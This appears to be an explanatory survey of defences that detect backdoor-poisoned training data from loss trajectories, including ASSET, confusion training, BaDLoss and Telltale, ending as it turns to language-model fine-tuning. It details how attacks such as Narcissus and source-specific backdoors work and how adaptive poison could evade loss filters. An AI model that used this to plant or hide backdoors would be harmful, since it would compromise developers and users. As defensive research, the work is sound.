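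Both methods can work with few trusted examples. ASSET caught at least 98% of the poison in two attacks with only ten trusted images, one for each class. Confusion training needed more. When Qi and colleagues reduced its trusted set from 2,000 images to 250, it still caught at least 84% of the poison in each attack, but its false positive rate rose to as much as 21.4%, because wrong labels on fewer images disrupt less of what the model has learned about clean data. Clean accuracy after retraining still stayed above 91%, because four fifths of CIFAR-10 is enough to train an accurate model.

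It matters more that the trusted examples resemble the clean part of the suspect data. Pan and colleagues tested ASSET on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with BadNets, using trusted images from other datasets. It caught 98.6% of the poisoned images when the trusted images came from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes, and 87.3% when they came from STL-10. When the trusted images were German traffic signs, it flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

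Poison among the trusted examples can also make ASSET fail. It caught 85.4% of the BadNets poison when one of the 1,000 trusted images was poisoned, but only 0.16% when ten were. The real networks are evidently much more sensitive to this contamination than the simplified formula predicts. If 5% of the suspect examples are poisoned, poisoning 1% of the trusted ones only lowers the factor in front of (C − P) from 5% to 4%.

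Pan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trusted data to help. If poisoned examples never occur naturally in clean data, some detector must be able to separate the two without error. A network may still be unable to find that detector from 1,000 trusted examples, and the condition may not hold for natural-looking poison, such as correctly labelled photographs of cats in hats.

### Later failures

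In 2025, Gao, Peng and colleagues (a different group from the designers of ASD) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, which presents a rival detector, Telltale. One of their tests used a source-specific backdoor, which works only when the trigger appears on images from a class the attacker chooses. To create it, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but leaves their labels correct, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger in those classes.

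| Training data | Poison caught by ASSET | Clean images flagged by ASSET | Poison caught by confusion training | Clean images flagged by confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-specific backdoor, 2% poison | 73.4% | 37.5% | 96.8% | 2.4% |
| Narcissus, 0.05% poison | 90.7% | 1.5% | 12.0% | 8.3% |
| Adaptive blended attack, 0.3% poison | 65.3% | 24.6% | 93.5% | 4.9% |
| No poison | – | 37.0% | – | 6.6% |

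ASSET did badly on the source-specific backdoor, even though it detected 73.4% of the poisoned images. In a dataset of 50,000 images, it would flag about 734 poisoned images and 18,400 clean ones, so fewer than 4% of the flagged images would be poisoned. Correctly labelled images with the trigger made up only 4% of the dataset, so they can explain only a small part of the false positives. ASSET also did badly on the adaptive blended attack, which includes such images too.

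The false positives on clean data are a more serious problem for everyday use, since most datasets are probably not poisoned. A defender who trusted ASSET's result would delete more than a third of a clean dataset and might wrongly accuse the people who supplied it. Gao and colleagues point out that ASSET assumes the dataset contains poison. If the dataset is clean, the model has no real difference to learn, but the inner step can still select the most unusual examples and raise their loss.

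This cannot be the whole explanation, because ASSET flagged only 1.5% of the clean images in the Narcissus test. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, only about 1 in 20 batches of 100 images contains a poisoned image, so the inner step would usually be choosing among clean images in that test too. It is unclear why 25 poisoned images should make such a large difference.

The evidence on confusion training is more consistent. Qi and colleagues found that it caught 100% of the poison in a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10 and flagged 2.2% of the images in a clean copy of the dataset. The later tests found a somewhat higher false positive rate on clean data, but confirmed that the method works against source-specific backdoors and fails against Narcissus, where it caught three of the 25 poisoned images.

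## BaDLoss and the comparison of whole loss trajectories

ASSET and confusion training change the training objective to separate the losses of poisoned and clean examples. Alex and colleagues, who also re-tested ABL, designed a defence called BaDLoss that keeps the ordinary objective. It records every example's loss during a short training run and flags examples whose losses develop differently from those of trusted examples. The defender does not have to decide in advance whether poisoned examples will have high or low losses.

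### Fast, slow and crossing trajectories

Alex and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with seven backdoor attacks, one at a time, and compared the average loss trajectories of the poisoned and clean images. The two differed for every attack, but the models learned some poisoned images faster than clean ones and others more slowly. In the Narcissus attack, the poisoned images had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A low-loss filter would miss these images at epoch 5, and any filter that relied on the loss at a single epoch would probably miss them around epoch 10.

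The pattern was just as mixed when all seven attacks were in the training data together. Images with a one-pixel trigger had a higher loss than clean images throughout training. The loss on Narcissus images and on images with a trigger hidden in their frequencies started above the loss on clean images and ended below it. Images with a small patch in the corner had a loss fairly close to that of clean images.

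Waiting until the end of training does not help either, because some clean examples finish with losses as low as those of poisoned ones (*Two Sides of the Same Coin*, 2026).

### How the poisoning rate changes learning speed

A model can learn the same trigger slowly at a low poisoning rate and quickly at a high one, as with the random-noise attack on CIFAR-10.

A likely reason is that poisoned images share a trigger, so their effects on the weights add up. Alex and colleagues trained on batches of 128 images. With 1% poison, an average batch contains only about 1.3 poisoned images, which do little to train the model to link the noise to the target label. The rest of the batch trains it to recognise objects, which raises its loss on the falsely labelled images. With 10% poison, an average batch contains about 13 poisoned images that all push the model to link the same noise pattern to the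 same label. It can then learn the link before it has learned to recognise the objects.

The effectiveness of a filter that discards low-loss images depends on the poisoning rate, which the attacker chooses. At a rate of 1%, the random-noise attack defeated a version of ABL modified to discard images instead of unlearning them. Against BaDLoss, the same attack succeeded only 1.66% of the time.

### The forerunner, Metadata Archaeology

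BaDLoss adapts a method for finding faults in ordinary datasets. *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022) introduced that method, which is based on the observation that models learn different kinds of examples at different speeds. In the paper's tests, models learned typical photographs fastest and photographs with random labels slowest.

They prepared a reference set of 250 examples for each kind of photograph, including typical ones, unusual ones, ones with random labels and ones with added visual noise. They trained a model on these sets together with the rest of the data and recorded every example's loss trajectory. To classify an unknown example, their program finds the 20 reference trajectories closest to the example's and counts how many belong to each kind. If 14 of the 20 come from photographs with random labels, the program gives the example a 70% chance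 of being mislabelled.

On ImageNet, this method identified the right kind of example about 82% of the time when there were four easily separated kinds. Accuracy fell to about 78% when Siddiqui and colleagues added two more kinds whose trajectories overlapped. They acknowledge that the method depends on the strong assumption that different kinds of examples have separable trajectories.

A defender who does not know what the attacker has done cannot prepare 250 examples of the poison. BaDLoss therefore uses only a reference set of clean images and measures how far each example is from it. It can detect new attacks this way, but it can no longer distinguish between kinds of unusual examples. A poisoned picture, a mislabelled one and a correctly labelled picture of a rare breed may all be far from the reference set.

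### How BaDLoss scores an example

BaDLoss works as follows:

1. The defender puts 250 trusted images into the training set and trains an ordinary model for 30% of the usual number of epochs, which is 30 epochs on CIFAR-10.
2. At the end of each epoch, the program computes the loss of every example with the weights fixed. Each example ends up with a trajectory of up to 30 losses.
3. For each suspect example, the program finds the 50 trusted trajectories closest to its own and combines the 50 distances into a score.
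4. The defender discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

BaDLoss trains on the trusted images so that their losses stay comparable with those of other clean images. Using 50 neighbours makes the score less dependent on any one trusted image. If the program used only the closest neighbour, a single poisoned image among the 250 trusted ones could make other poison of the same kind look clean. Alex and colleagues did not test how much poison the trusted set can contain before the method fails.

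The distance between two trajectories is the ordinary straight-line distance. For trajectories a and b over three epochs, it is

√((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + (a₃ − b₃)²)

The table gives some invented trajectories and their distances from a single trusted one.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 | – |
| Ordinary clean | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
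| Fast | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.60 |
| Slow | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| Crossing | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.94 |

The fast example's losses differ from the trusted trajectory by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.6. The squares of these differences add up to 2.57, so its distance is the square root of that, 1.60. The slow example's distance is 1.75, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag both, while a low-loss filter would catch only the fast example. The crossing example has the same loss as the trusted trajectory at epoch 2, so neither a low-loss nor a high-loss filter would flag it then. Its distance over all three epochs is still more than five times that of the ordinary clean example.

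However, distances can be much larger for examples the model learns slowly than for those it learns quickly. Loss cannot fall below zero, so even an example with zero loss at every epoch would be only 2.41 from this trusted trajectory. Loss has no upper limit, and a clean photograph with a wrong label might have a loss of 4.6 at every epoch, for a distance of 5.86. If the dataset contains many such photographs, they will rank above any poison that the model learns quickly, and the defender will have to discard them first.

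BaDLoss requires little extra computation. A forward pass over the data takes about a third as long as a full training epoch, so the detection run on CIFAR-10 takes about as long as 40 epochs, with 30 for training and the equivalent of 10 for measuring losses. The final model then trains for 100 epochs on 60% of the data, which is equivalent to about 60 full epochs. The total is roughly the same as for ordinary training on the whole dataset. The losses also need little storage. For the 1.2 million images in ImageNet-1k, the full version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes, 15 epochs of losses take up 72 megabytes.

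### Several attacks at once

Researchers usually test a defence against one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues argue that a dataset collected from the web could contain poison from several independent attackers, or several kinds of poison from one attacker who wants a better chance of success. They combined five to seven attacks in each dataset. This lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point in CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet).

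Most of the backdoors still worked when combined, but some affected each other. On GTSRB, the one-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% alongside the others. In their 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch attack, which used the same corner of the image, trained the network to attend to that corner. On CIFAR-10, combining the attacks lowered the one-pixel attack's success rate from 67% to 35%.

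Combined attacks can also break assumptions that hold for a single attack. Some defences look for one class that behaves unlike the rest, but when many classes are under attack, none stands out. A filter that removes the lowest-loss images may fill its quota with images from whichever attack the model learned best. This seems to have happened to the modified version of ABL on CIFAR-10. It reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 5% and that of the frequency attack to 15%. Losses for these two attacks ended below those of clean images. The patch and both blending attacks still succeeded at least 94% of the time.

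The table compares BaDLoss with the average of eight other defences. Alex and colleagues did not run the others on ImageNet-1k.

| Dataset | Attacks | Poisoning rate | Success rate without a defence | Average with other defences | With BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | 8% | 81.12% | 63.44% | 7.98% |
| GTSRB | 6 | 10% | 89.24% | 74.83% | 10.29% |
| Imagenette | 5 | 9% | 72.81% | 41.74% | 19.17% |
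| ImageNet-1k | 5 | 0.28% | 88.57% | – | 15.61% |

The average understates how well the best competing defences did. On Imagenette, Cognitive Distillation reduced the average attack success rate to 24.68% and kept clean accuracy at 88.1%, compared with 85.6% for BaDLoss. On GTSRB, one defence slightly beat BaDLoss, with an average attack success rate of 9.66%, but its clean accuracy fell to 72%. No other defence came close to BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB while keeping clean accuracy above 80%.

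The averages also don't show that some attacks got through BaDLoss. The clean-label attack SIG still succeeded 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, 46% on ImageNet-1k and 53% on Imagenette, where it succeeded only 57% of the time without a defence. Its images have correct labels, so their trajectories may be close to those of clean images. The patch attack also succeeded 36% of the time on Imagenette. Alex and colleagues suspect that losses vary more from epoch to epoch in a dataset of only about 9,500 images, and advise against using BaDLoss on small datasets.

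Sudden jumps in the loss also cause errors. When the data contained several attacks, the average training loss sometimes rose sharply for an epoch. BaDLoss leaves out any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the average of the last three epochs it kept, but Alex and colleagues say the instability still harms detection.

The results also vary between runs. In separate tests on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, the average attack success rate was 11.35% instead of 7.98%, almost entirely because the random-noise attack succeeded 30% of the time instead of 6%. With other types of network, the average ranged from 3% to 16%, and the network with the lowest average was only 59% accurate on clean images.

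### Why BaDLoss discards so much data

About 8% of the images in the combined CIFAR-10 test were poisoned, yet BaDLoss discarded 40%. The next table shows what happened when Alex and colleagues changed this share.

| Share discarded | Clean accuracy | One-pixel attack | Patch attack | Narcissus | Average of all seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.33% | 39.27% | 93.60% | 99.70% | 82.24% |
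| 20% | 90.95% | 2.58% | 86.39% | 95.79% | 60.24% |
| 30% | 89.88% | 0.79% | 41.32% | 80.11% | 33.25% |
| 40% | 88.43% | 0.92% | 1.71% | 7.81% | 11.35% |
| 50% | 85.75% | 1.27% | 2.14% | 1.80% | 6.39% |

A perfect ranking would have removed all the poison in the first 10%. In the test, discarding 10% did not lower the average success rate, so many clean images must have been further from the trusted trajectories than much of the poison. The one-pixel attack, whose images kept an unusually high loss, was the first of the three in the table to fail. The patch attack, whose losses stayed close to those of clean images, kept working until the defender had discarded far more data.

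This weakens the comparison with other filters. Spectral Signatures, which looks for unusual internal features, discarded only 15% of CIFAR-10 and left an average attack success rate of 46%. BaDLoss left a higher rate when it discarded 20%, and nobody tested Spectral Signatures at 40%. BaDLoss has a clearer advantage on GTSRB, where it reduced the average success rate to 48% by discarding 10% of the images, while Spectral Signatures left it at 81% after discarding 15%.

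Alex and colleagues chose the 40% figure using attack success rates on CIFAR-10, which a real defender could not measure without knowing the triggers. They used the same figure on the other datasets, so the results there are better evidence of what a defender could expect.

Discarding so much data makes the final model less accurate. When CIFAR-10 contained only one attack at a time, BaDLoss lowered average clean accuracy from 92% to 85% and the average attack success rate from 79% to 4%. Most of these attacks poisoned about 500 images, but BaDLoss discarded 20,000. A defender who had reason to expect little poison could discard fewer, but the combined test suggests that some attacks would then succeed.

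BaDLoss did much worse on GTSRB when only one attack was present at a time. The attacks' average success rate was 33%, compared with 10% when all six were present. Neural Cleanse, an older defence, reduced the average for single attacks to 10%, with higher clean accuracy. Alex and colleagues note the difference between the single-attack and six-attack results but do not explain it.

Trusted examples can support a much more selective filter. *SCR* (2026) describes a detector that compares each image's internal features, instead of its losses, with those of clean reference images. Across twelve attacks, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of the clean images on each of three datasets. However, it is designed for attacks with a single target class, and extending it to several is still future work.

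### The cost to rare classes

BaDLoss discards clean images from rare classes more often than those from common ones. In the combined test on GTSRB, it discarded 25.5% of the clean images in the largest tenth of the classes, which had about 1,300 images each, and 52.5% in the smallest tenth, which had about 140 each. That would leave about 66 images in a class of 140.

Alex and colleagues suggest that small classes have more erratic losses because the model sees fewer examples of them. The choice of neighbours may add to the problem. If a class makes up 0.5% of the data, a random set of 250 trusted images will contain one or two from that class, so at least 48 of the 50 neighbours that determine an image's score will come from other classes. Including a minimum number of trusted images from every class might help, but Alex and colleagues did not test this.

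Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this harm, because a classifier can score well overall and still do badly on signs that are rare in the training data. On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell only from 97.1% to 94.8%, but Alex and colleagues do not report accuracy for the rare classes separately.

BaDLoss discarded 95.1% of the poisoned images in the combined GTSRB test, but fewer than a quarter of the images it discarded were poisoned. Out of every 1,000 images, about 100 were poisoned, and BaDLoss discarded 400, of which about 95 were poisoned and about 305 were clean.

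### Poison that keeps pace with clean data

BaDLoss detects poison only if the model learns it at an unusual speed. Alex and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the defence could choose poison whose losses fall at the same pace as those of clean images. The attacker can partly control this pace through the poisoning rate. If the model learns an attack more slowly than clean data at a low rate and faster at a high one, the pace may be close to normal at some rate in between.

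A poisoned image that follows the average clean trajectory would be close to many trusted images, so it would get a lower score than most clean images. Discarding more data would then raise the poisoning rate. If 5% of a dataset is poisoned and BaDLoss discards 40% of the images without catching any poison, the rate rises to 8.3%.

The published paper discusses this kind of attack but does not test it. Alex and colleagues argue that it would require too many training runs to be practical. That is not very reassuring, because Gao, Bai and colleagues had already defeated ABL with triggers of this kind. Those triggers failed against ASD, which trains its model in an unusual way, but BaDLoss measures losses during ordinary training, which an attacker can predict more easily.

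The defender could make prediction harder by changing the detection run. Alex and colleagues suggest larger batches or a different network, mainly to make the trajectories more stable and easier to separate.

The patch attack is limited evidence of what a partial match would achieve. It made no attempt to evade BaDLoss, yet its average loss stayed fairly close to that of clean images. BaDLoss still stopped it, but only after discarding 40% of the data. A closer match would presumably make the defender discard more clean images, until filtering was no longer worthwhile.

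### Why self-supervised training weakens the signal

All these tests used labelled images. In contrastive learning, a common form of self-supervised learning, the program makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It then trains the model to give the two copies similar internal features and to give different pictures different ones. In one standard version, the loss for a picture is

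−ln [e^(a/τ) / (e^(a/τ) + sum of e^(b/τ) over the other pictures)]

Here, a is the similarity between the two copies of a picture, each b is the similarity between that picture and another picture, and τ is a fixed setting. The loss is low when the model can distinguish a picture's copy from the others.

A model trained with labels can reach a loss near zero on poisoned pictures by recognising only the trigger, but in contrastive learning the trigger is not enough. Suppose a batch contains five poisoned pictures and the model detects only their trigger. It then represents all five identically, so the fraction inside the logarithm can be at most 1/5, and the loss cannot fall below 1.61. To reach a lower loss, the model has to learn what else is in each picture, as it does for clean ones.

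*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang et al., 2023) adds that the attack itself depends on this ordinary content. Contrastive training has no labels to connect the trigger with the target class, so the attacker puts the trigger on pictures of that class, and the model connects the two because they occur together. When Li and colleagues made the trigger stronger in supervised training, the attack's success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there. In contrastive training it rose and then fell, because a very strong trigger drowned out the content that tied the poisoned pictures to the target class.

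The model therefore learns the trigger and the ordinary content of poisoned pictures together. Across three contrastive methods and three datasets, the losses on poisoned and clean pictures fell at similar rates. This included BYOL, although the calculation with five poisoned pictures does not apply to it because BYOL does not compare a picture with other pictures.

Li and colleagues tested ABL's low-loss ranking under supervised and contrastive training, using CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. In supervised training, the 1% of images that ABL isolated included 92.8% of the poison. In contrastive training, the isolated 1% included only 2.4% of the poison, little better than the 1% expected from a random choice. When ABL isolated 10% of the images, it caught 56.0% of the contrastive poison, but nearly all the isolated images were clean.

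BaDLoss would probably have the same problem, since it needs the trajectories to differ. In the 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues expected it to work far worse in contrastive learning. The published version omits this prediction, and neither version includes a test of it. ASSET, which creates its own difference in loss, worked in self-supervised tests.

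## Telltale and the frequency pattern of the loss

BaDLoss needs a set of trusted examples, and the defender has to decide how much of the dataset to discard. Gao and colleagues, the 2025 group that re-tested ASSET and confusion training, designed Telltale to work without trusted examples or a guess at the poisoning rate. Like BaDLoss, Telltale uses loss trajectories, but only the part after the model has converged and further training barely improves it. It looks for patterns in how each example's loss fluctuates during those epochs.

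Gao and colleagues designed Telltale for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to model developers. They report that one such vendor, clickworker, has about 6 million freelancers. A vendor doesn't control the models its customers train, so it needs to clean the data once, before selling it. The data may be pictures, recordings or text, and customers may use it for tasks other than classification.

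A simple rule that flags high or low losses would not be enough to detect poisoned images. In CIFAR-10 tests with a universal backdoor, which works on any image with the trigger, the loss on poisoned images stayed below that on clean ones. With a source-specific backdoor, the losses overlapped, and the poisoned ones were often higher. With Narcissus, the poisoned loss was higher throughout a 400-epoch run, whereas Alex and colleagues had seen it drop below the clean loss after epoch 10.

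### From losses to clusters

Telltale works in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the whole suspect dataset and record each example's loss at every epoch.
2. Monitor the loss on a validation set. Once it has almost stopped changing for several epochs, treat the model as converged. Discard the earlier losses and continue training for a fixed number of epochs.
3. Train a small network to compress each remaining series of losses and reconstruct it. Keep the compressed version, which should contain less random noise.
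4. Apply a Fourier transform, which converts the compressed series into frequencies.
5. Group the examples with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, and remove those that fall outside the clean cluster.

In tests of four universal backdoors on CIFAR-10, training lasted 120 epochs and Telltale used only the last 25 to 34 epochs. The validation set probably need not be free of poison, because a few poisoned examples would hardly change when its average loss levels off.

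### A frequency transform on four losses

A Fourier transform describes a series of numbers as a sum of waves that rise and fall at different speeds. Suppose that an example's losses in four successive epochs are a, b, c and d. The transform gives the strength of three components:

- constant level: a + b + c + d
- slow wave, with one cycle every four epochs: √((a − c)² + (b − d)²)
- fast wave, with one cycle every two epochs: |a − b + c − d|

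The table applies these formulas to four made-up examples.

| Example | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Constant level | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 |

All four examples have the same average, highest and lowest loss, so a filter based on any of these figures could not separate them. The straight-line distance that BaDLoss uses would also group them incorrectly, because A is closer to C (0.28) than to B (0.40), even though A fluctuates at the same speed as B and not C. When the distance is measured between the three strengths instead, A and B are identical, and A and C are 0.49 apart.

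The strengths leave out timing, which the transform records separately as the phase of each wave. A and B differ in phase because A's loss is high when B's is low. Strength and phase together contain exactly the same information as the original losses, but the transform helps because examples that fluctuate in the same way at different times now have strengths in common. In Gao and colleagues' plots, strength alone separated poisoned images from clean ones fairly well, phase alone did worse, and using both separated almost all of them.

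Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to the model learning two tasks, one from the clean examples and one from the poisoned ones. If a late training step slightly weakens the model's response to the trigger, the loss should rise on many poisoned images at once, whereas losses on clean images depend on a much wider range of features. This explanation is plausible, but Telltale transforms the compressed series, whose numbers may no longer correspond to particular epochs. The made-up example is therefore only a rough guide to what the method computes, and the support for each step is mainly experimental.

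The next table shows what happened when Gao and colleagues changed or removed steps, using a universal backdoor in 1% of CIFAR-10.

| Version | Poison caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Losses from all epochs | 90.21% | 2.13% |
| No compression | 85.17% | 35.30% |
| No Fourier transform | 83.30% | 40.10% |
| Neither compression nor transform | 68.50% | 47.12% |

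Dropping the early epochs helped even more with Narcissus, raising the share of poison caught from 84% to 96%. The large increases in false positives in the last three rows may be partly due to the clustering settings. Removing a step changes the distances between examples, so settings that suit the complete method may not suit the reduced versions.

### Clustering without trusted examples

DBSCAN groups examples that lie close together. The user chooses a radius and a minimum number of neighbours, which Gao and colleagues set to 5 and 4. An example with enough neighbours within the radius is put in the same cluster as those neighbours. If any of them also has enough neighbours, the cluster expands to include those too, and so on. Examples in sparse regions remain outside every cluster.

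Telltale uses DBSCAN, which does not require the user to choose the number of clusters. This matters because a clean dataset should form only one. Gao and colleagues also tried k-means, which always produces the number of clusters the user sets. With two clusters, k-means caught 97.12% of the poison in a poisoned dataset but also flagged 50.97% of a clean one. Another method with a fixed number of clusters flagged 42.84% of the clean dataset, while Telltale with DBSCAN flagged 1.24%.

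### Results on images, audio, text and regression

| Data | Attack | Poisoning rate | Poison caught | Clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Narcissus | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | Source-specific | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
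| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Source-specific | 1% | 98.65% | 0.75% |
| Spoken commands | Cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits | Random noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |
| Film reviews | Misspelled word | 3% | 99.42% | 0.17% |
| Questions sorted by type | Added word | 1% | 95.44% | 0.38% |
| Face photographs, predicting age | White square | 1% | 100% | 0.04% |

The last row shows a regression task, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The attack made the model estimate an age of 50 for any face with the trigger. Telltale can handle such tasks because it uses only the loss.

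Gao and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Telltale caught 98.30% of the poison at a rate of 0.5% and 99.45% at 5%, and flagged about 0.2% of the clean images at both rates. The tests, including those on Narcissus, cover rates from 0.05% to 5%. Telltale also caught 99.50% of the poison in a set of only 5,000 images used to adapt an existing model.

Gao and colleagues say in their abstract that Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poison and flagged at most 0.61% of the clean examples in all their tests. In their detailed results, however, it caught slightly less than 95.52% of the poison in the spoken digits and the questions, and flagged more than 0.61% of the clean images in ImageNet and the clean copy of CIFAR-10. The differences are small, and even the weakest of these results is good compared with those of most earlier detectors.

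The Narcissus result is based on only 25 poisoned images, of which Telltale caught 24. Telltale also flagged about 305 clean images, so only about 7% of the images it flagged were poisoned, compared with about 86% for BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%.

A vendor could not tell from the number of flagged images whether an attack had taken place. Telltale flagged about 620 images in the clean copy of CIFAR-10, about 580 with 1% BadNets poison and about 330 with Narcissus. The vendor would have to examine the flagged images or check whether an unusual number came from one contributor.

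The trained model misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale wrongly flagged in the WaNet and ISSBA tests. Telltale also missed 67 poisoned images in the WaNet test and 14 in the ISSBA test. The model did not assign the target label to about 60% of these missed images, and Gao and colleagues conclude that those images have no backdoor effect.

The Telltale paper does not report attack success rates after removing the flagged examples and retraining, which would have shown whether the remaining poison could still implant a backdoor. In the WaNet test it probably could not, since the 67 remaining images are about 0.13% of the dataset and Gao and colleagues could not get WaNet to work well even at 1%. Narcissus is harder to judge because it works with so few images, but a single remaining image seems unlikely to be enough.

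### Adaptive attacks and independent tests

Gao and colleagues tested Telltale against the adaptive blended attack, which is designed to evade detectors that examine a model's internal features. Telltale caught 95.33% of the poisoned images and flagged 1.97% of the clean ones, its highest false positive rate in any test. The attack also puts its trigger on some correctly labelled images, but these made up only 0.3% of the dataset, so most of the false positives must have been images without the trigger.

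This evidence is useful, but it does not show what an attacker who knew about Telltale could do. The adaptive blended attack makes poisoned images hard to separate from clean ones in the model's internal features, but it is not designed to imitate the late fluctuations in clean images' losses. Those fluctuations depend on details of training that the attacker does not control, so they may be harder to imitate than the overall speed of learning, though no published test has settled this.

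No other research group appears to have published a re-test of Telltale. The conference's reviewers reproduced the source-specific result using code and processed data from Gao and colleagues. This checks the calculations but not whether the method works on new data. The comparison with rival detectors has indirect support from *RPP* (2026), in which confusion training caught 22.1% of Narcissus poison and ASSET caught 92.1%, close to the figures Gao and colleagues found.

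Defences often do worse outside their original setting, so independent tests are important. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and re-tested a selection that did not include Telltale. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, only META-SIFT stopped the attacks while keeping accuracy high. The others either let attacks through or made the model nearly useless on clean images. Telltale's one test on this dataset is encouraging, but it covered a single attack and started from a pretrained model.

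### Poison must be a minority with a shared pattern

Without trusted examples, a defender who finds two clusters has to assume that the larger one is clean. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this assumption failed for a different detector, which splits each class into two clusters and flags one only if it is small enough. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, poisoned examples made up half of the target class, and the detector flagged nothing.

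Telltale should be less vulnerable to this problem because it clusters the whole dataset at once, and the same poison would make up only a tenth of all the examples. However, Gao and colleagues did not test poisoning rates above 5%, so it is unclear how well the method works when poison is common.

Poison that is too rare or varied may cause the opposite problem. Some defences for language models cluster examples by the frequency transform of their gradients (the changes to the weights that would reduce each example's loss). *GradSentry* (2026) warns that this approach needs enough data, especially when the clean and poisoned groups differ greatly in size, and *ProtegoFed* (2026) warns that small or unbalanced samples can bias the clusters. Telltale found 24 of the 25 Narcissus images among 50,000 despite the large difference in size. However, all 25 came from one attack, and Gao and colleagues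 did not test several attacks in the same dataset.

Clean examples can also form unusual groups. *Loss Knows Best* (2026), a study of labelling errors in video, notes that rare events and ambiguous scenes can have high losses. Telltale flagged only 0.18% of the clean images in a traffic-sign dataset where some classes had nine times as many images as others. That average does not show whether the false positives were concentrated in the rare classes.

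### Training past convergence

Telltale requires a complete training run before the vendor can remove anything. Abad and colleagues note that papers on backdoor defences rarely report running times, and Gao and colleagues give only the number of epochs for Telltale. Most of their CIFAR-10 runs lasted 120 epochs, while detection with BaDLoss takes about as long as 40 epochs. The published demonstration of Telltale takes less than three hours on a laptop, but it starts from losses that Gao and colleagues had already recorded, so that time excludes training. The vendor has to train the model and run Telltale only once, however many customers buy the data.

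The Narcissus test ran for much longer, 400 epochs, and Telltale kept only the losses from epoch 378 onwards. In the other tests on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, it treated the model as converged before epoch 100. Twenty-five poisoned images are unlikely to delay convergence by almost 300 epochs, so the difference probably comes from other training settings. A vendor would have to choose its training settings without knowing which attack to expect. Gao and colleagues do not report how well Telltale detects Narcissus in a 120-epoch run.

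The model also has to keep changing after it converges. If the learning rate becomes very small near the end of training, each example's loss will hardly change from one epoch to the next, leaving little pattern to find. The defender can avoid this by choosing a different learning rate schedule, since nobody needs to use the detection model afterwards.

A more basic obstacle is that training may make only a few passes over the data, which leaves few losses per example. Four losses per example give the three strengths in the made-up table, two give only a constant level and one wave, and one gives no wave. The shortest series in Gao and colleagues' image tests had 14 losses, from the last 14 epochs of a 30-epoch run on ImageNet. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so an ordinary training run would not produce the series that Telltale needs.

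## Loss filters on language models, from 2023 to 2026

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of which is used only once. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, often written by contractors or users, that pair instructions with good answers. Fine-tuning can take several passes over the data, which lets a defender choose when to measure the losses. Nearly all tests of loss filters on language models concern fine-tuning.

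### The loss of an answer

A fine-tuning example has an instruction, often an input such as a film review, and a reference answer. Its loss is usually the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability that the target model assigns to a token given the instruction, the input and the earlier part of the answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01, their losses are 0.105, 0.693 and 4.61, and the answer's loss is 1.80.

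When the answer is a single token, such as "positive", the loss is calculated the same way as for an image classifier. In a long answer, averaging the loss over all tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If 95 tokens have a loss of 0.5 and five have a loss of 8, the average is 0.875, which may be no higher than the average for a difficult clean answer.

Researchers also use perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss, so the three-token answer has a perplexity of about 6. Some filters use a separate model, such as the small, older GPT-2, to measure the perplexity of the input instead of the answer. Input perplexity measures how odd the wording of a question is, which can reveal a trigger made of meaningless characters. It doesn't show whether the answer is right, and it stays the same throughout the target model's training, while the loss of the answer changes as the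 model learns the poison.

### A high-loss filter for instruction data

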